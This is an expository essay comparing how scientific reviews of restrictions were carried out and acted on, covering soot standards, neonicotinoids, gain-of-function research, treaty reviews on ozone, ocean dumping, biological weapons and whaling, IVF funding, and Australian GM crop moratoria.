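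Someone also has to carry out the results of a finished review. In July 2026 a federal judge ruled that the EPA had broken the law by missing its deadline to identify the areas that fail the 2024 soot standard, according to SEJ's *EPA Violated Key Soot Standard in Clean Air Act, Court Rules* (2026). A bill in Congress would require a review every ten years instead of five and let the EPA administrator consider whether a standard is likely to be attainable, according to Mondaq's *House Committee Passes Significant Clean Air Act Amendments*. Ripon Advance's *Carter's CLEAR Act advances to full House for action* reported that a House committee approved the bill 27 to 23 in January 2026.

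### The European restriction on neonicotinoids

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that spread through a plant's tissues and poison insects that feed on any part of it. Farmers mostly apply them as a coating on seeds. In January 2013 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks for the European Union, reported that some uses of three neonicotinoids, clothianidin, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam, endangered honeybees. Bees could encounter the chemicals in dust from sowing and in nectar and pollen. EFSA also listed many gaps in the data, especially on wild bees.

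In April 2013, fifteen member states voted for a restriction, eight voted against and four abstained. Neither side had the weighted majority needed to approve or reject it, so the decision passed to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which adopted the restriction in May. From December 2013, farmers could not use the three chemicals on spring-sown cereals or on crops that attract bees, such as maize, oilseed rape and sunflowers. Greenhouse use and a few other uses were exempt.

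This ban had no end date, although newspapers often described it as lasting two years. The preamble to the regulation stated that the Commission would begin reviewing new scientific information within two years, but it set no date for finishing the review. A preamble also does not bind an institution as an article of the regulation would.

The Commission kept this promise. In May 2015 EFSA invited researchers, companies, farmers and beekeepers to send in data, and it later did its own search of the scientific literature. The restriction applied to farming but allowed experiments, so researchers could gather evidence while it was in force. In 2017 scientists published the results of large field trials in Germany, Hungary and Britain, funded largely by the manufacturers Bayer and Syngenta. Treated oilseed rape weakened honeybee colonies over the winter in Hungary but did no lasting harm to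 them in Germany.

EFSA postponed its conclusions more than once before publishing them in February 2018, having considered more than 1,500 studies. It found that most uses of the three chemicals posed a risk to honeybees or wild bees. The risk varied with the crop and with how bees were exposed, but for each outdoor use EFSA found at least one kind of exposure that it could not judge safe. Bees could also pick up residues from flowers that grew in a field after the treated crop. In April, 16 member states voted to ban all outdoor use, 4 voted against and 8 abstained, and this time the majority was large enough for the ban to pass. Use in permanent greenhouses remained exempt.

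The review thus made a provisional restriction both broader and more lasting. It is debatable how much of this the evidence alone explains. EFSA assessed the risks to bees with a demanding method that it had published in 2013 and that the member states had never formally endorsed. Manufacturers complained that hardly any pesticide could pass it. European law also requires a company to show that its product is safe, so every gap in the data counted against the chemicals. If the review had required proof of harm instead, the same studies might well have led to a different result. The EU's General Court nevertheless upheld the 2013 restriction in May 2018, and the Court of Justice rejected Bayer's appeal in 2021.

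EU pesticide approvals also expire unless the manufacturer obtains a renewal. The manufacturers withdrew their applications, and the last of the three approvals expired in 2020. Letting the approvals lapse favoured caution, unlike a sunset clause on a prohibition, which lets an activity resume if nobody acts.

Meanwhile, several countries made exceptions to the restrictions that the reviewers had helped to write. For years they used emergency permits, valid for up to 120 days, to let farmers keep sowing treated seed, mainly for sugar beet. In January 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that governments could not do this for seeds that the EU had expressly banned.

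### The American pause on gain-of-function research

The gain-of-function research that alarmed people alters a virus in ways that may make it more deadly or more contagious. Researchers do this to learn which changes would make a natural strain dangerous, and critics fear that an altered virus could escape. Influenza researchers had voluntarily halted some of this work in 2012. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus.

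On 17 October 2014 the White House and the health department stopped new federal funding for experiments that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible through the air among mammals. They asked scientists already doing such work, whoever paid for it, to stop voluntarily.

The pause had no end date. It was to last until a deliberative process had led the government to adopt a new policy. Under Australia's review clause, by contrast, Parliament could receive a report and leave its laws unchanged without breaking its promise. The American government had presented its pause as an interim measure, and only a new policy could complete the process. But the government faced no deadline, and researchers whose projects had stopped had no legal means to hurry it.

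The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a standing body of outside scientists and security experts, was to make the review's recommendations. The National Academies held two public symposia to hear other views. A consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, assessed the risks and benefits, and the philosopher Michael Selgelid analysed the ethics.

Gryphon's assessment, about a thousand pages long, compared altered viruses with natural strains and estimated how much each change would add to the damage if a virus escaped. Most changes added little because natural strains at least as bad already existed, but a small number could make a pandemic more likely or more severe. The firm had little information on how often laboratory workers make mistakes, so it used error rates from other industries. It could therefore rank experiments by relative risk much more confidently than it could estimate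 the absolute chance of a disaster.

The advisory board concluded in its May 2016 report that only a small subset of the research needed extra oversight, namely work likely to produce a virus both highly transmissible among people and highly virulent. Existing rules did not cover all of this work. The board recommended that officials review such proposals individually before funding them, and thought that some experiments should never receive funding because their risks outweighed any benefit.

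The pause continued for another nineteen months. The Obama White House issued guidance in January 2017. In December 2017 the health department adopted a framework based on it, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day. The NIH had stopped 21 projects and had already let 10 resume as exceptions.

Under the new framework, the NIH referred a proposal to a departmental panel if it expected the work to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that might cause a pandemic. The panel weighed risks against benefits and asked whether a safer method could answer the same question. It met in private, and the public learned that the panel had approved two influenza projects only from a report in the journal *Science* in February 2019. By early 2023 only a handful of projects had gone through the process. Perhaps very few proposals were dangerous enough to need review, or perhaps the NIH referred too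 few. Congress's auditors suspected that the NIH could refer too few, because the framework didn't say how likely a dangerous result had to be before a proposal needed referral.

The advisory board proposed a wider system in 2023, and in May 2024 the White House issued a policy that covered more pathogens and gave universities more of the work of identifying risky experiments. President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was to take effect.

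The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the White House science office replaced the 2024 policy, which it had 120 days to do. The definition covered any infectious agent or toxin, while the 2014 pause had covered three kinds of virus. The order also barred funding for such work in countries of concern, including China and Iran, and required the new policy to provide for its own review at least every four years. The NIH told grant holders to identify affected projects by the end of June, and that summer it moved to suspend dozens, including studies of tuberculosis. The science office missed its early September 2025 deadline for the new policy.

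The 2025 suspension therefore outlasted its timetable. The earlier suspension had no timetable, but it would probably have outlasted one too. Because the new order set a date, critics could see that the government was late. But the order set no consequence for missing the date, so the suspension continued by default.

### Where the four cases agree and differ

| Restriction | Promised review | Review completed | What decision-makers then did |
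|---|---|---|---|
| Australian cloning and embryo laws, 2002 | Report by 19 December 2005 | On the last day | Allowed research cloning under licence |
| The same laws as amended in 2006 | Report by 12 December 2010 | 27 May 2011 | Left the relevant parts of the embryo Act alone, at least until October 2016 |
| US soot standards | Review every five years | 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012, 2020 | Tightened the annual limit in 2012, kept it in 2006 and 2020 |
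| EU neonicotinoid restriction, 2013 | Review to start within two years | February 2018 | Banned all outdoor use |
| US gain-of-function pause, 2014 | No date | May 2016 | Lifted the pause and reviewed projects individually |

In every case the restriction stayed in force while the experts worked, and none of the reports bound the people who received it. Delay was common, and officials could delay most easily where the promise was vague. The Commission could meet its deadline by opening a file. Only the American air-quality law gave outsiders a way to enforce both the timetable and the duty to respond, which they have often needed.

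The Clean Air Act also shows the limits of enforcement. A judge can order an agency to finish a review and explain its decision, but in 2020 a reshaped committee and an administrator who agreed with it produced a review that appeared timely, and their successors reversed it within four years. Australia used ad hoc committees, so there was no standing membership to reshape between reviews. However, each review depended on someone appointing a committee, and in 2010 the minister was late in doing so.

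When a restriction continues by default, the people who want it changed have to push for the change. Australian stem cell scientists and American virologists had projects waiting and spokesmen to press for them, and both groups won changes. The families who would have gained from a stricter lead limit were scattered and mostly unaware of it, and it took lawsuits to get the review done. These are only a few cases, and the politics differed in each, but they suggest that drafters should not rely on affected parties to demand a review if they expect a restriction to need tightening or worry about harm to people who cannot speak for themselves.

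The burden of proof probably mattered as much as the timetable. EFSA had to find the pesticides safe before it could clear them, while the Lockhart committee would support a prohibition only if objections were strong and widely shared. Equally uncertain evidence would therefore tend to keep a restriction in place under EFSA's test and loosen it under Lockhart's.

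## Treaty review conferences and their scientific panels

A parliament can change its own law whenever a majority wants to, but governments bound by a treaty restriction need one another's agreement. They therefore usually decide in advance when they will meet to reconsider the restriction and how many of them must agree to change it. Some treaties also set up a scientific body to report before the meeting.

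Most treaties let governments avoid being bound by decisions they oppose. Where the rules allow objections, a government that formally objects by a deadline remains a member but does not have to obey the decision. This option makes governments more willing to accept majority voting, but the restriction may then fail to bind the states most eager to break it. A government can also leave the treaty.

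The voting rule matters because a treaty restriction normally continues until the parties change it. If adopting the restriction took three quarters of the votes, lifting it usually does too, and slightly more than a quarter of the voters can then keep it in force indefinitely.

| Restriction | When the parties reconsider | Who supplies the science | Agreement needed for a change | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
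| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Yearly meetings, with an assessment at least every four years | Three standing panels | Consensus if possible, otherwise two thirds, with majorities of both richer and developing countries | Leave, on a year's notice |
| Radioactive dumping at sea | Yearly meetings, with a review of the ban every 25 years | Panels appointed for the task | Two thirds of those present | Object within 100 days, or leave |
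| Biological weapons | A review conference about every five years | No scientific body | Consensus in practice | Leave, on three months' notice |
| Commercial whaling | Every year until 2012, every two years since | A standing Scientific Committee | Three quarters of the votes cast | Object within 90 days, or leave |

### Ozone: assessments with a quick way to act on them

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. They drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, the gas that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to freeze their use of halons, a group of firefighting chemicals.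 Nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic loss, and research aircraft were still collecting the decisive evidence the month the delegates signed.

The delegates who negotiated the Montreal Protocol expected to know more soon, so they required regular reviews. Since 1990, the parties have had to assess the controls at least every four years on the basis of current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment. There are now three panels. One studies the atmosphere, another studies the effects of ultraviolet light on people, crops and ecosystems, and the third examines which substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals exist and what they cost. Many members of the third panel and its committees come from companies that make or use these chemicals, because they know whether a substitute works.

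The parties can act on a report by "adjustment", which tightens the timetable for chemicals that the treaty already covers. A government proposes a change, and the treaty's secretariat sends it to all parties at least six months before their meeting. The parties must try for consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. The new timetable binds every party six months after the official notice goes out, without ratification, and governments cannot opt out. To add a new chemical, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

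The parties used adjustments almost at once. The 1989 assessment showed that chlorine in the upper atmosphere would keep rising even if every country complied with the treaty, and in 1990 the parties replaced the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. The 1991 assessment reported that ozone was also thinning over the populated middle latitudes in spring and summer. The following year the parties moved the CFC phase-out in industrial countries forward to 1996 and the halon phase-out to 1994. In 2007 they moved the phase-out of HCFCs, which had replaced many CFCs, forward by ten years. In 2016 they had to use an amendment to limit HFCs, later substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate, because the treaty did not cover those chemicals.

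The panels also helped the parties respond to a violation. In 2018 American government scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. The parties asked the panels for reports outside the four-year cycle. In 2019 researchers traced a large share of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after Chinese inspections.

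Governments disagreed sharply in Montreal about costs and timing, but none of them wanted less ozone, and the delegates could bring their interests closer together. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, announced in 1988 that it would stop production. From 1990, a fund financed by richer countries covered the extra cost of switching to substitutes in developing countries. The panels could also answer the question the delegates had to decide, by calculating how much chlorine would remain in the atmosphere under different timetables and whether industry could meet them. The adjustment rule then let the parties act within months. They have adopted every adjustment by consensus, though the possibility of a vote may have made consensus easier to reach.

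Even in this treaty, the assessments had less influence where the parties' aims diverged. Industrial countries were due to stop using methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, in 2005, except for "critical" uses without a practical substitute. American strawberry and tomato growers said they still needed it, and the United States pressed for large exemptions. The parties called a special meeting in 2004 and allowed American growers more than a third of the amount the country had used in 1991. The exemptions then shrank over more than a decade. The technical panel could judge each request, but how large a farmer's loss had to be for a use to count as critical was partly a political question.

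### Radioactive waste: a moratorium that waited for a verdict

From the 1940s, several countries dumped radioactive waste at sea. The London Convention, a 1972 treaty on dumping at sea, banned this for the most dangerous material, such as spent reactor fuel. It allowed the dumping of low-level waste, which is less hazardous but much bulkier and therefore expensive to treat on land. Most scientists thought this posed minimal environmental risk. Greenpeace began a campaign against all radioactive dumping in 1978 and won the support of Spain, the Nordic countries and several Pacific island states. In 1983 the parties to the convention adopted a voluntary moratorium until a panel of experts could report in 1985.

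The 1985 report reached no conclusion about low-level waste. As Herzog and Parson recount, the parties then extended the moratorium indefinitely and asked a new panel to consider, by 1993, the scientific, political, legal, economic and social aspects of dumping. The panel worked for six years and found no evidence of significant harm. It also stressed in general terms the importance of protecting the sea, so both sides could quote it. Greenpeace had said from the start that dumping raised moral and social issues as well as environmental risks, and doubted that a scientific assessment would sway the countries determined to continue.

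Most governments changed their positions for other reasons. Britain planned to keep dumping but had to stop when its seafarers' union refused to handle the waste. The United States and Japan came to support a permanent ban. In 1993 a report disclosed that the Soviet Union had routinely dumped waste while officially denying it. In October of that year, Russia openly dumped hundreds of tons in the Sea of Japan. The next month the parties voted to ban the dumping of all radioactive waste, with none against and Russia, China, Britain, France and Belgium abstaining. Russia used its right to object and did not accept the ban until 2005, after Japan had promised money for a treatment plant on land.

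The treaty required amendments of this kind to be based on scientific or technical considerations, and the panel's finding of no significant harm hardly supported a total ban. But the panel could not tell a Pacific island state how much risk, however small, it should accept from another country's waste. After the vote, Britain, France and Japan continued to argue that the ban was a needless concession to public fear.

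The review was a compromise with those who doubted the ban on dumping radioactive waste at sea. According to the IMO, the UN shipping agency that hosts the treaty's secretariat, the parties had to complete a scientific study of all radioactive waste except high-level waste within 25 years of the ban's entry into force on 20 February 1994. The later London Protocol repeats this requirement and allows the parties to consider any other factors they think appropriate.

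The first study was therefore due in 2019. The parties conducted it by reviewing studies that others had already completed, according to an IMO text republished by Maritime Cyprus. No party had reported deliberate dumping since 1993, and none had expressed interest in allowing it again. The ban remained in force, and the next review is due in 2044.

No government asked for a change, so the reviewers had no dispute to settle. The countries that had once dumped waste had long since found other ways to dispose of it, so a longer or better study would probably have had the same outcome. In 2023 Japan began to release treated water from the wrecked Fukushima nuclear plant through a tunnel under the seabed, and China objected. Japan maintained that the ban did not apply because the dumping treaties cover disposal from ships and structures at sea, not outflow from land.

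### Biological weapons: reviews without a scientific body

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors. Its drafters called for a conference after five years to review how the treaty was working, taking account of new scientific developments. The parties have held nine such conferences, most recently in late 2022.

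Each government prepares for the review conferences with its own experts and submits its own papers. In 2006 the parties created a support unit of only a few people, which compiles background material. Nobody is responsible for assessing the science on behalf of all the members, and the final text requires consensus.

The review conferences of the Biological Weapons Convention have had some success. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information every year about their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. They have also repeatedly confirmed that the ban covers organisms altered by new techniques, which prevents a government from arguing that genetic engineering created a loophole. The treaty was easy to keep up to date in this way because it bans agents according to their purpose rather than from a list.

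Five years is a long time in biology, however. Researchers showed in 2012 that the CRISPR system could cut DNA at a chosen place, and by the next conference in 2016 laboratories around the world were using it to edit genes. The parties have tried several times to follow the science more closely. They put scientific developments on the agenda of yearly meetings between 2012 and 2015, but at the 2016 conference they did not agree to proposals for an advisory body. From 2018 they held yearly expert meetings on these developments, where governments exchanged views without drawing joint conclusions.

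The 2022 conference went further and decided to develop two mechanisms, one for reviewing science and technology and another to help poorer countries benefit from peaceful uses of biology. It left the details to a working group open to all members, which was also to discuss how to check compliance. Members disagreed about whether the reviewers should be a small panel of selected experts or a body open to every government, and many favoured a combination. In December 2024 the group's chairman proposed a package that would have set up both mechanisms, which had wide support but did not win consensus. The group met again in August 2025 and still could not agree. The next review conference must take place by 2027.

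Links to other proposals were also an obstacle to the science mechanism. Some developing countries would not accept it without the assistance mechanism, and some governments wanted progress on compliance as part of the same bargain. Under consensus, tying proposals together gives each government more reasons to refuse. An earlier effort on compliance ended in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft inspections agreement that negotiators had worked on for more than six years.

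The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a rough idea of whether a scientific body would have made a difference to the treaty against biological weapons. It has a standing Scientific Advisory Board of 25 experts, and its member states can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote. The board warned that police could not safely spray sedating drugs such as fentanyl as an aerosol. In 2021 the member states voted by a large majority, over Russian opposition, that such use was inconsistent with the treaty. An advisory body for biological weapons could similarly tell governments which new techniques matter, but finding out whether a particular state was cheating would take inspections. Distrust over cheating has divided the members of the biological weapons treaty for decades.

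### Whaling: a clear answer that the parties did not use

The whaling moratorium is a difficult case for any claim that good science changes treaty decisions. It has lasted forty years, although the International Whaling Commission had a standing scientific body, a promised date for a review and, eventually, a clear answer to its question.

Fifteen whaling nations set up the International Whaling Commission in 1946 to conserve whale stocks so that the industry could develop in an orderly way. Through the 1960s the commission ignored its scientists and set catch limits much too high. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024), whalers took nearly 70,000 whales a year in that decade. A UN conference called for a ten-year moratorium in 1972, but the commission declined to adopt one. Governments that opposed whaling then joined the commission,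 and by 1982 it had 37 members.

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1986 season. That was one vote more than the required three-quarters majority of votes cast. The commission was to keep the zero limits under review, based on the best scientific advice. By 1990 at the latest, it was to assess their effects on whale stocks and consider setting other limits.

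The members had thus promised to consider changing the moratorium, but not to vote again on whether to keep it. Caron (1995), in *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission*, points out that opponents of the moratorium therefore needed three quarters of the votes to remove it.

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected in time and so were not bound. Japan and Peru later withdrew their objections, Japan under pressure from the United States, whose law called for cutting the fishing rights of countries that undermined the commission's work. Canada, which had already stopped commercial whaling, left the commission.

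The Scientific Committee began a long study of the main whale stocks, and its 1990 report concluded that some could sustain limited catches. The full assessment took longer than planned, as the commission's secretary acknowledged in *Whither Whaling?* (Gambell, 1992). He wrote that Antarctic minke whales, then estimated at three quarters of a million, and those in the North Atlantic should be able to sustain modest catches. Governments, he added, would also consider whether hunters could kill whales humanely and would take into account the growing belief that whales were worth at least as much alive as dead.

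The committee's other task was to find a method for setting safe catches with imperfect data. Over more than eight years it developed the Revised Management Procedure, using computer simulations to test whether whale stocks would survive if the data were wrong. The procedure allowed no catch from any population below 54 per cent of its size before whaling began. The committee endorsed it unanimously.

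At the commission's 1993 meeting in Kyoto, the members declined to adopt the procedure, and the committee's chairman, the British biologist Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. In his letter, he asked what the point was of "having a scientific committee" if the members treated its unanimous advice with contempt. According to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, Hammond stressed that adopting the procedure would not have ended the moratorium. The members would still have had to agree on humane killing and international observers.

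Some of the resistance was reasonable. *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a reader's letter in The Independent, replied that the scientists' simulations had not yet convinced anybody outside the committee, and asked whether Hammond expected a whaling minority to rule the commission. The committee later had to lower its figures for Antarctic minke whales, to about 515,000 for the surveys of 1992 to 2004, though it had designed the procedure to allow for such errors. Any method of calculating safe catches also depends on honest catch reports, and members learned that the Soviet Union had for years hidden large catches, including blue, humpback and right whales.

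The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) accepted the procedure as the completed scientific part of a future system of whaling controls, but barred its use until members had agreed on everything else, above all an inspection scheme. Ending the moratorium now depended on a negotiation with no deadline.

That negotiation lasted twelve years. According to the commission's own account, *The 'moratorium'*, the issues still open in 2001 included how many international observers to use, how to track ships, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, and who would pay. In 2004 the chairman proposed a package that set a date for the moratorium to end and initially restricted whaling to national waters. Some governments refused any link between agreeing on controls and lifting the moratorium. In 2005 Japan put a similar system to the vote.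 It lost by 23 votes to 29, with 5 abstentions, and would have needed 39 votes to pass. In 2006 the working group reported that the talks remained at an impasse.

Later in the 2006 meeting, the members adopted, by 33 votes to 32, a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. A coalition of whale campaigners announced the vote in a press release published by Scoop, *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*. The declaration had no legal effect. Comparing the 2005 and 2006 votes helps separate the effect of the voting rule from that of the members' aims. In 2005 Japan would have lost even under simple majority voting. In 2006 a simple majority might have been enough to begin lifting the moratorium, although some governments that voted for the declaration might not have voted for whaling itself.

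Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under its objection to the moratorium. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission in 1992, rejoined ten years later with a disputed reservation to the moratorium, and resumed whaling in 2006. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. In 2024 the remaining members voted 37 to 12, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution supporting the moratorium, partly as a precaution against other threats to whales, such as climate change and fishing nets. The review promised in the 1982 decision was to rest on different grounds.

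At the International Whaling Commission's meeting in Hobart, Australia, in September and October 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and four other governments proposed that members discuss the sustainable use of whales, with a path back to commercial whaling. Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reported that the proposal was dropped on the last day, leaving the moratorium intact. The three-quarters majority rule has also blocked a proposal from the other side, a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, which failed by one vote in 2024 and failed again in Hobart.

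Iceland may soon give up whaling without any decision by the commission. Its government plans to submit a bill in February 2027 that could ban the hunt, according to AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026). A ban would leave Norway and Japan as the only countries still whaling commercially.

The International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling exempts hunting by indigenous communities in places such as Alaska and Greenland. The members set separate limits for these hunts, with advice from the same Scientific Committee and under the same three-quarters rule that apply to commercial whaling. In 2024 the committee reported that the existing limits would not harm the stocks, and the commission renewed them for six years without a vote. Almost all the members accept that these communities may hunt, so the remaining question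 is how many whales they can safely take, which biologists can answer.

Scientific advice had not always been enough even for subsistence whaling. In 2012 the members refused a new quota for Greenland and approved one only two years later. In 2018 they therefore made the limits renew automatically, provided that a community does not ask for more whales and the condition of the stock has not changed. The comparison with commercial whaling isn't exact, because subsistence hunters take few whales and have more public sympathy. But the committee's findings now directly affect whether subsistence limits are renewed, and its advice on commercial whaling has never had such an effect.

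## What happens when nobody decides: lapse or continuation

The moratorium on commercial whaling continues by default because the members of the International Whaling Commission cannot agree to change it. A review changes nothing until somebody acts on it, so the default can matter more than what the reviewers found, as it did with American funding for research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF).

### The Ethics Advisory Board

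In 1975 the US health department adopted rules that barred it from funding IVF research until an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed the proposal. According to Cook-Deegan, the national commission behind the rules wanted such a board so that worthwhile studies could go ahead in exceptional cases. The board, which worked from 1977 to 1980, found some IVF research acceptable and recommended changing the rules to accommodate it, but the health secretary never accepted this advice.

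In 1980 the board lost its budget to a new presidential commission on medical ethics, which wrote reports but did not review research proposals. The board shut down, but the rule requiring its review remained in force, so the department could not fund IVF research.

In 1985 Congress suspended funding for some research on fetuses until a new congressional committee on bioethics could comment. The committee operated for eight months and lost its funding in 1989 without having issued a report. The suspension continued until 1993, when President Clinton persuaded Congress to lift the restrictions.

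The default IVF ban applied only to federal money. It stopped the work that officials could supervise, while private clinics carried on with patients' fees and donations. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment observed that the government had given up its most direct means of influencing embryo research and infertility treatment.

Any health secretary could have appointed a new board, but only Otis Bowen came close, and he left office just before he would have signed its charter. Forgetfulness probably doesn't fully explain the others' inaction. They may have been content with a ban they never had to propose or defend.

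### The argument for lapse

The argument that restrictions should lapse runs roughly as follows:

1. Legislators adopt a moratorium on a new technology because they know little about it, and they will know more later.
2. A restriction without an end date tends to outlive its reason, because legislators are short of time and some people come to profit from the restriction.
3. If the restriction lapses unless renewed, its supporters have to make their case again, and they can win if the reason is still good.
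4. Restrictions should therefore lapse unless the legislature renews them.

The first premise is true, but it supports letting a moratorium lapse only if later evidence tends to be reassuring. Later evidence on recombinant DNA was reassuring, but reviewers of neonicotinoids and soot came to want tighter limits.

The second premise is plausible, but a crowded timetable that keeps a useless restriction in force can also let a useful one lapse, as the gaps in Israel's moratorium show. There are also vested interests on both sides. A company that wants to resume a profitable activity has to change the law if the moratorium continues by default, but if the moratorium lapses by default, it only has to delay a bill until the term runs out.

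The third premise is the weakest. Supporters with a good case can still lose, because opponents need to block a renewal bill only once and the people the restriction protects may have no vote. A deadline also does not guarantee that anyone will argue the case afresh, as the yearly renewals of the Dickey-Wicker amendment show.

### The argument for continuation

People who want restrictions to continue usually start from the cost of a mistake:

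1. Lifting a restriction too early may cause harm that nobody can undo.
2. Keeping a restriction too long only delays a benefit, which will still be available later.
3. When nobody has settled which mistake is more likely, it is better to risk the one that can be corrected.
4. Restrictions should therefore continue until somebody decides to lift them.

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value", and agree that it can be worth giving something up for. Politicians make this argument too. When the Australian state of Victoria decided to allow genetically modified canola, an oilseed crop, the Labor MP Tammy Lobato objected to "releasing something into the environment which can never be recalled", according to Green Left's *Brumby GM canola decision sparks Labor opposition* (2007).

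Tasmania offers a partial test of that claim. Researchers grew modified canola there in trials between 1998 and 2000, and the state has made the landholders manage the sites strictly ever since. In July 2026 the Tasmanian Government (2026) announced simpler rules for 77 sites, because research had shown that canola seed does not stay in the soil indefinitely. So a small release was reversible, but officials took about 25 years to feel sure. Statewide commercial planting would presumably be much harder to reverse. The argument is stronger still for a virus that spreads among people, and weaker for a product a regulator can withdraw from shops.

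The second premise is harder to defend, because people who need a benefit at a particular time often lose it when it is delayed. A couple who could not conceive in 1980 could hardly wait until 1993 for the government to start funding research. Farmers don't get back the income they would have earned in past seasons. If a restriction continues by default for long enough, its effect can no longer accurately be called a delay.

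People can imagine an irreversible disaster following from almost any new technology. Unless supporters of a restriction have to show that the harm is plausible as well as permanent, the argument from irreversible harm would justify keeping every restriction forever.

### A worked example

The argument for lapse is mostly about how often legislatures fail to act, while the argument for continuation is mostly about how serious a mistake would be. The small example below combines the two, using assumed figures chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

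Suppose that a moratorium comes up for reconsideration after five years, with one chance in four that it is still needed. If it is needed and lapses, it causes harm worth $40 million. If it is no longer needed and continues for another five years, the public loses $10 million in benefits. When the legislature acts, it makes the right decision. Mistakes therefore happen only when it fails to act:

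- Expected cost of lapse = chance of inaction × chance that the restriction is still needed × harm.
- Expected cost of continuation = chance of inaction × chance that the restriction is no longer needed × lost benefit.

If legislators were equally likely to fail to act under either default, the chance of inaction would affect the size of both losses but not which was larger. But a deadline probably makes them more likely to act. For example, they might fail to act 10 per cent of the time when the restriction would otherwise lapse, and 50 per cent of the time when it would otherwise continue.

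| Inaction if the default is lapse | Inaction if the default is continuation | Harm from a wrongful lapse | Expected cost of lapse | Expected cost of continuation | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | $40 million | $1 million | $3.75 million | Lapse |
| 10% | 50% | $400 million | $10 million | $3.75 million | Continuation |
| 50% | 50% | $40 million | $5 million | $3.75 million | Continuation |

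If the deadline works well, lapse is the better default as long as the harm is less than fifteen times the lost benefit. If the deadline makes no difference, that threshold falls to three times. The case for lapse therefore relies on the deadline working, and it weakens as the possible harm grows.

The example covers only one deadline. If the chance of inaction is 10 per cent each time, the chance of at least one lapse over five deadlines is about 41 per cent. Israel did worse, missing at least three of its five. But the Knesset closed every gap within months, and a short gap does the full harm only if somebody takes advantage of it. The losses from continuation also add up, because the public loses another $10 million each time the legislature leaves an unneeded restriction in place.

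Inaction is also unlikely to be random. Legislatures may be most likely to neglect a restriction when the people harmed by wrongly keeping it or letting it lapse have little influence. For those people, the default largely determines the outcome.

### Genetically modified crops in four Australian states

The Australian states can be roughly compared because they faced the same crops at the same time. In 2003 the federal regulator licensed two types of genetically modified canola as safe for people and the environment. The states could still restrict the crops, but only for marketing reasons. Several imposed moratoria to find out whether foreign buyers would avoid Australian grain.

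| State | End date in the law | What reviewers found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 2006, moved to 2008, 2011 and 2021 | In 2007, that the industry was ready to grow modified canola | Allowed canola in 2008, and let the rest of the ban lapse in 2021 |
| Victoria | 29 February 2008 | In 2007, that ending the ban would bring A$115 million over eight years | Let the ban lapse on time |
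| South Australia | 2019, moved to 2025 | In 2007, that the state should lift the ban except on Kangaroo Island; in 2019, that it cost more than it earned | Lifted the ban in 2020, except on Kangaroo Island |
| Tasmania | 2019, moved to 2029 | In 2014, that extending the ban would have a net cost of A$1.5 million | Still in force |

All four moratoria had an end date, so the default was lapse in every state. What differed was how governments used it.

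Victoria's government announced in November 2007 that it would let its moratorium on GM canola expire. It had a report from a three-member panel chaired by the state's chief scientist, and the support of the main farming bodies listed in the Government of Victoria's *Farmers in Victoria, Australia to get choice on GM canola* (2008). The ban would end by itself, so the government did not have to win a vote. The American health secretaries had also relied on inaction, but in their case it kept a ban in place. Some of the Victorian government's own MPs complained that it had decided in secret and should have allowed a debate.

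New South Wales also appointed a panel before its deadline. In the debate on New South Wales Parliament's *Gene Technology (GM Crop Moratorium) Amendment Bill 2007* (2007), the minister explained that the panel had compared extending the law with the canola ban, extending it without the ban, and letting it expire. It recommended extending the law without the ban. Parliament then reversed the default for new crops by prohibiting all modified food crops. The minister could approve each one only after checking that the industry could keep it apart from other grain.

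In 2011 the minister introduced a bill to extend New South Wales's moratorium law on genetically modified crops by ten years, a month before it was due to expire. Her speech, in New South Wales Parliament's *Gene Technology (GM Crop Moratorium) Amendment (Postponement of Expiry) Bill 2011* (2011), cited the 2007 review but no newer one. In 2021 the government let the law lapse, as it had announced in advance. The same law protected farmers from legal claims by seed companies if modified plants turned up in their fields without their knowledge. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *NSW lifts ban on genetically modified crops* noted that this protection would expire with the ban unless Parliament preserved it.

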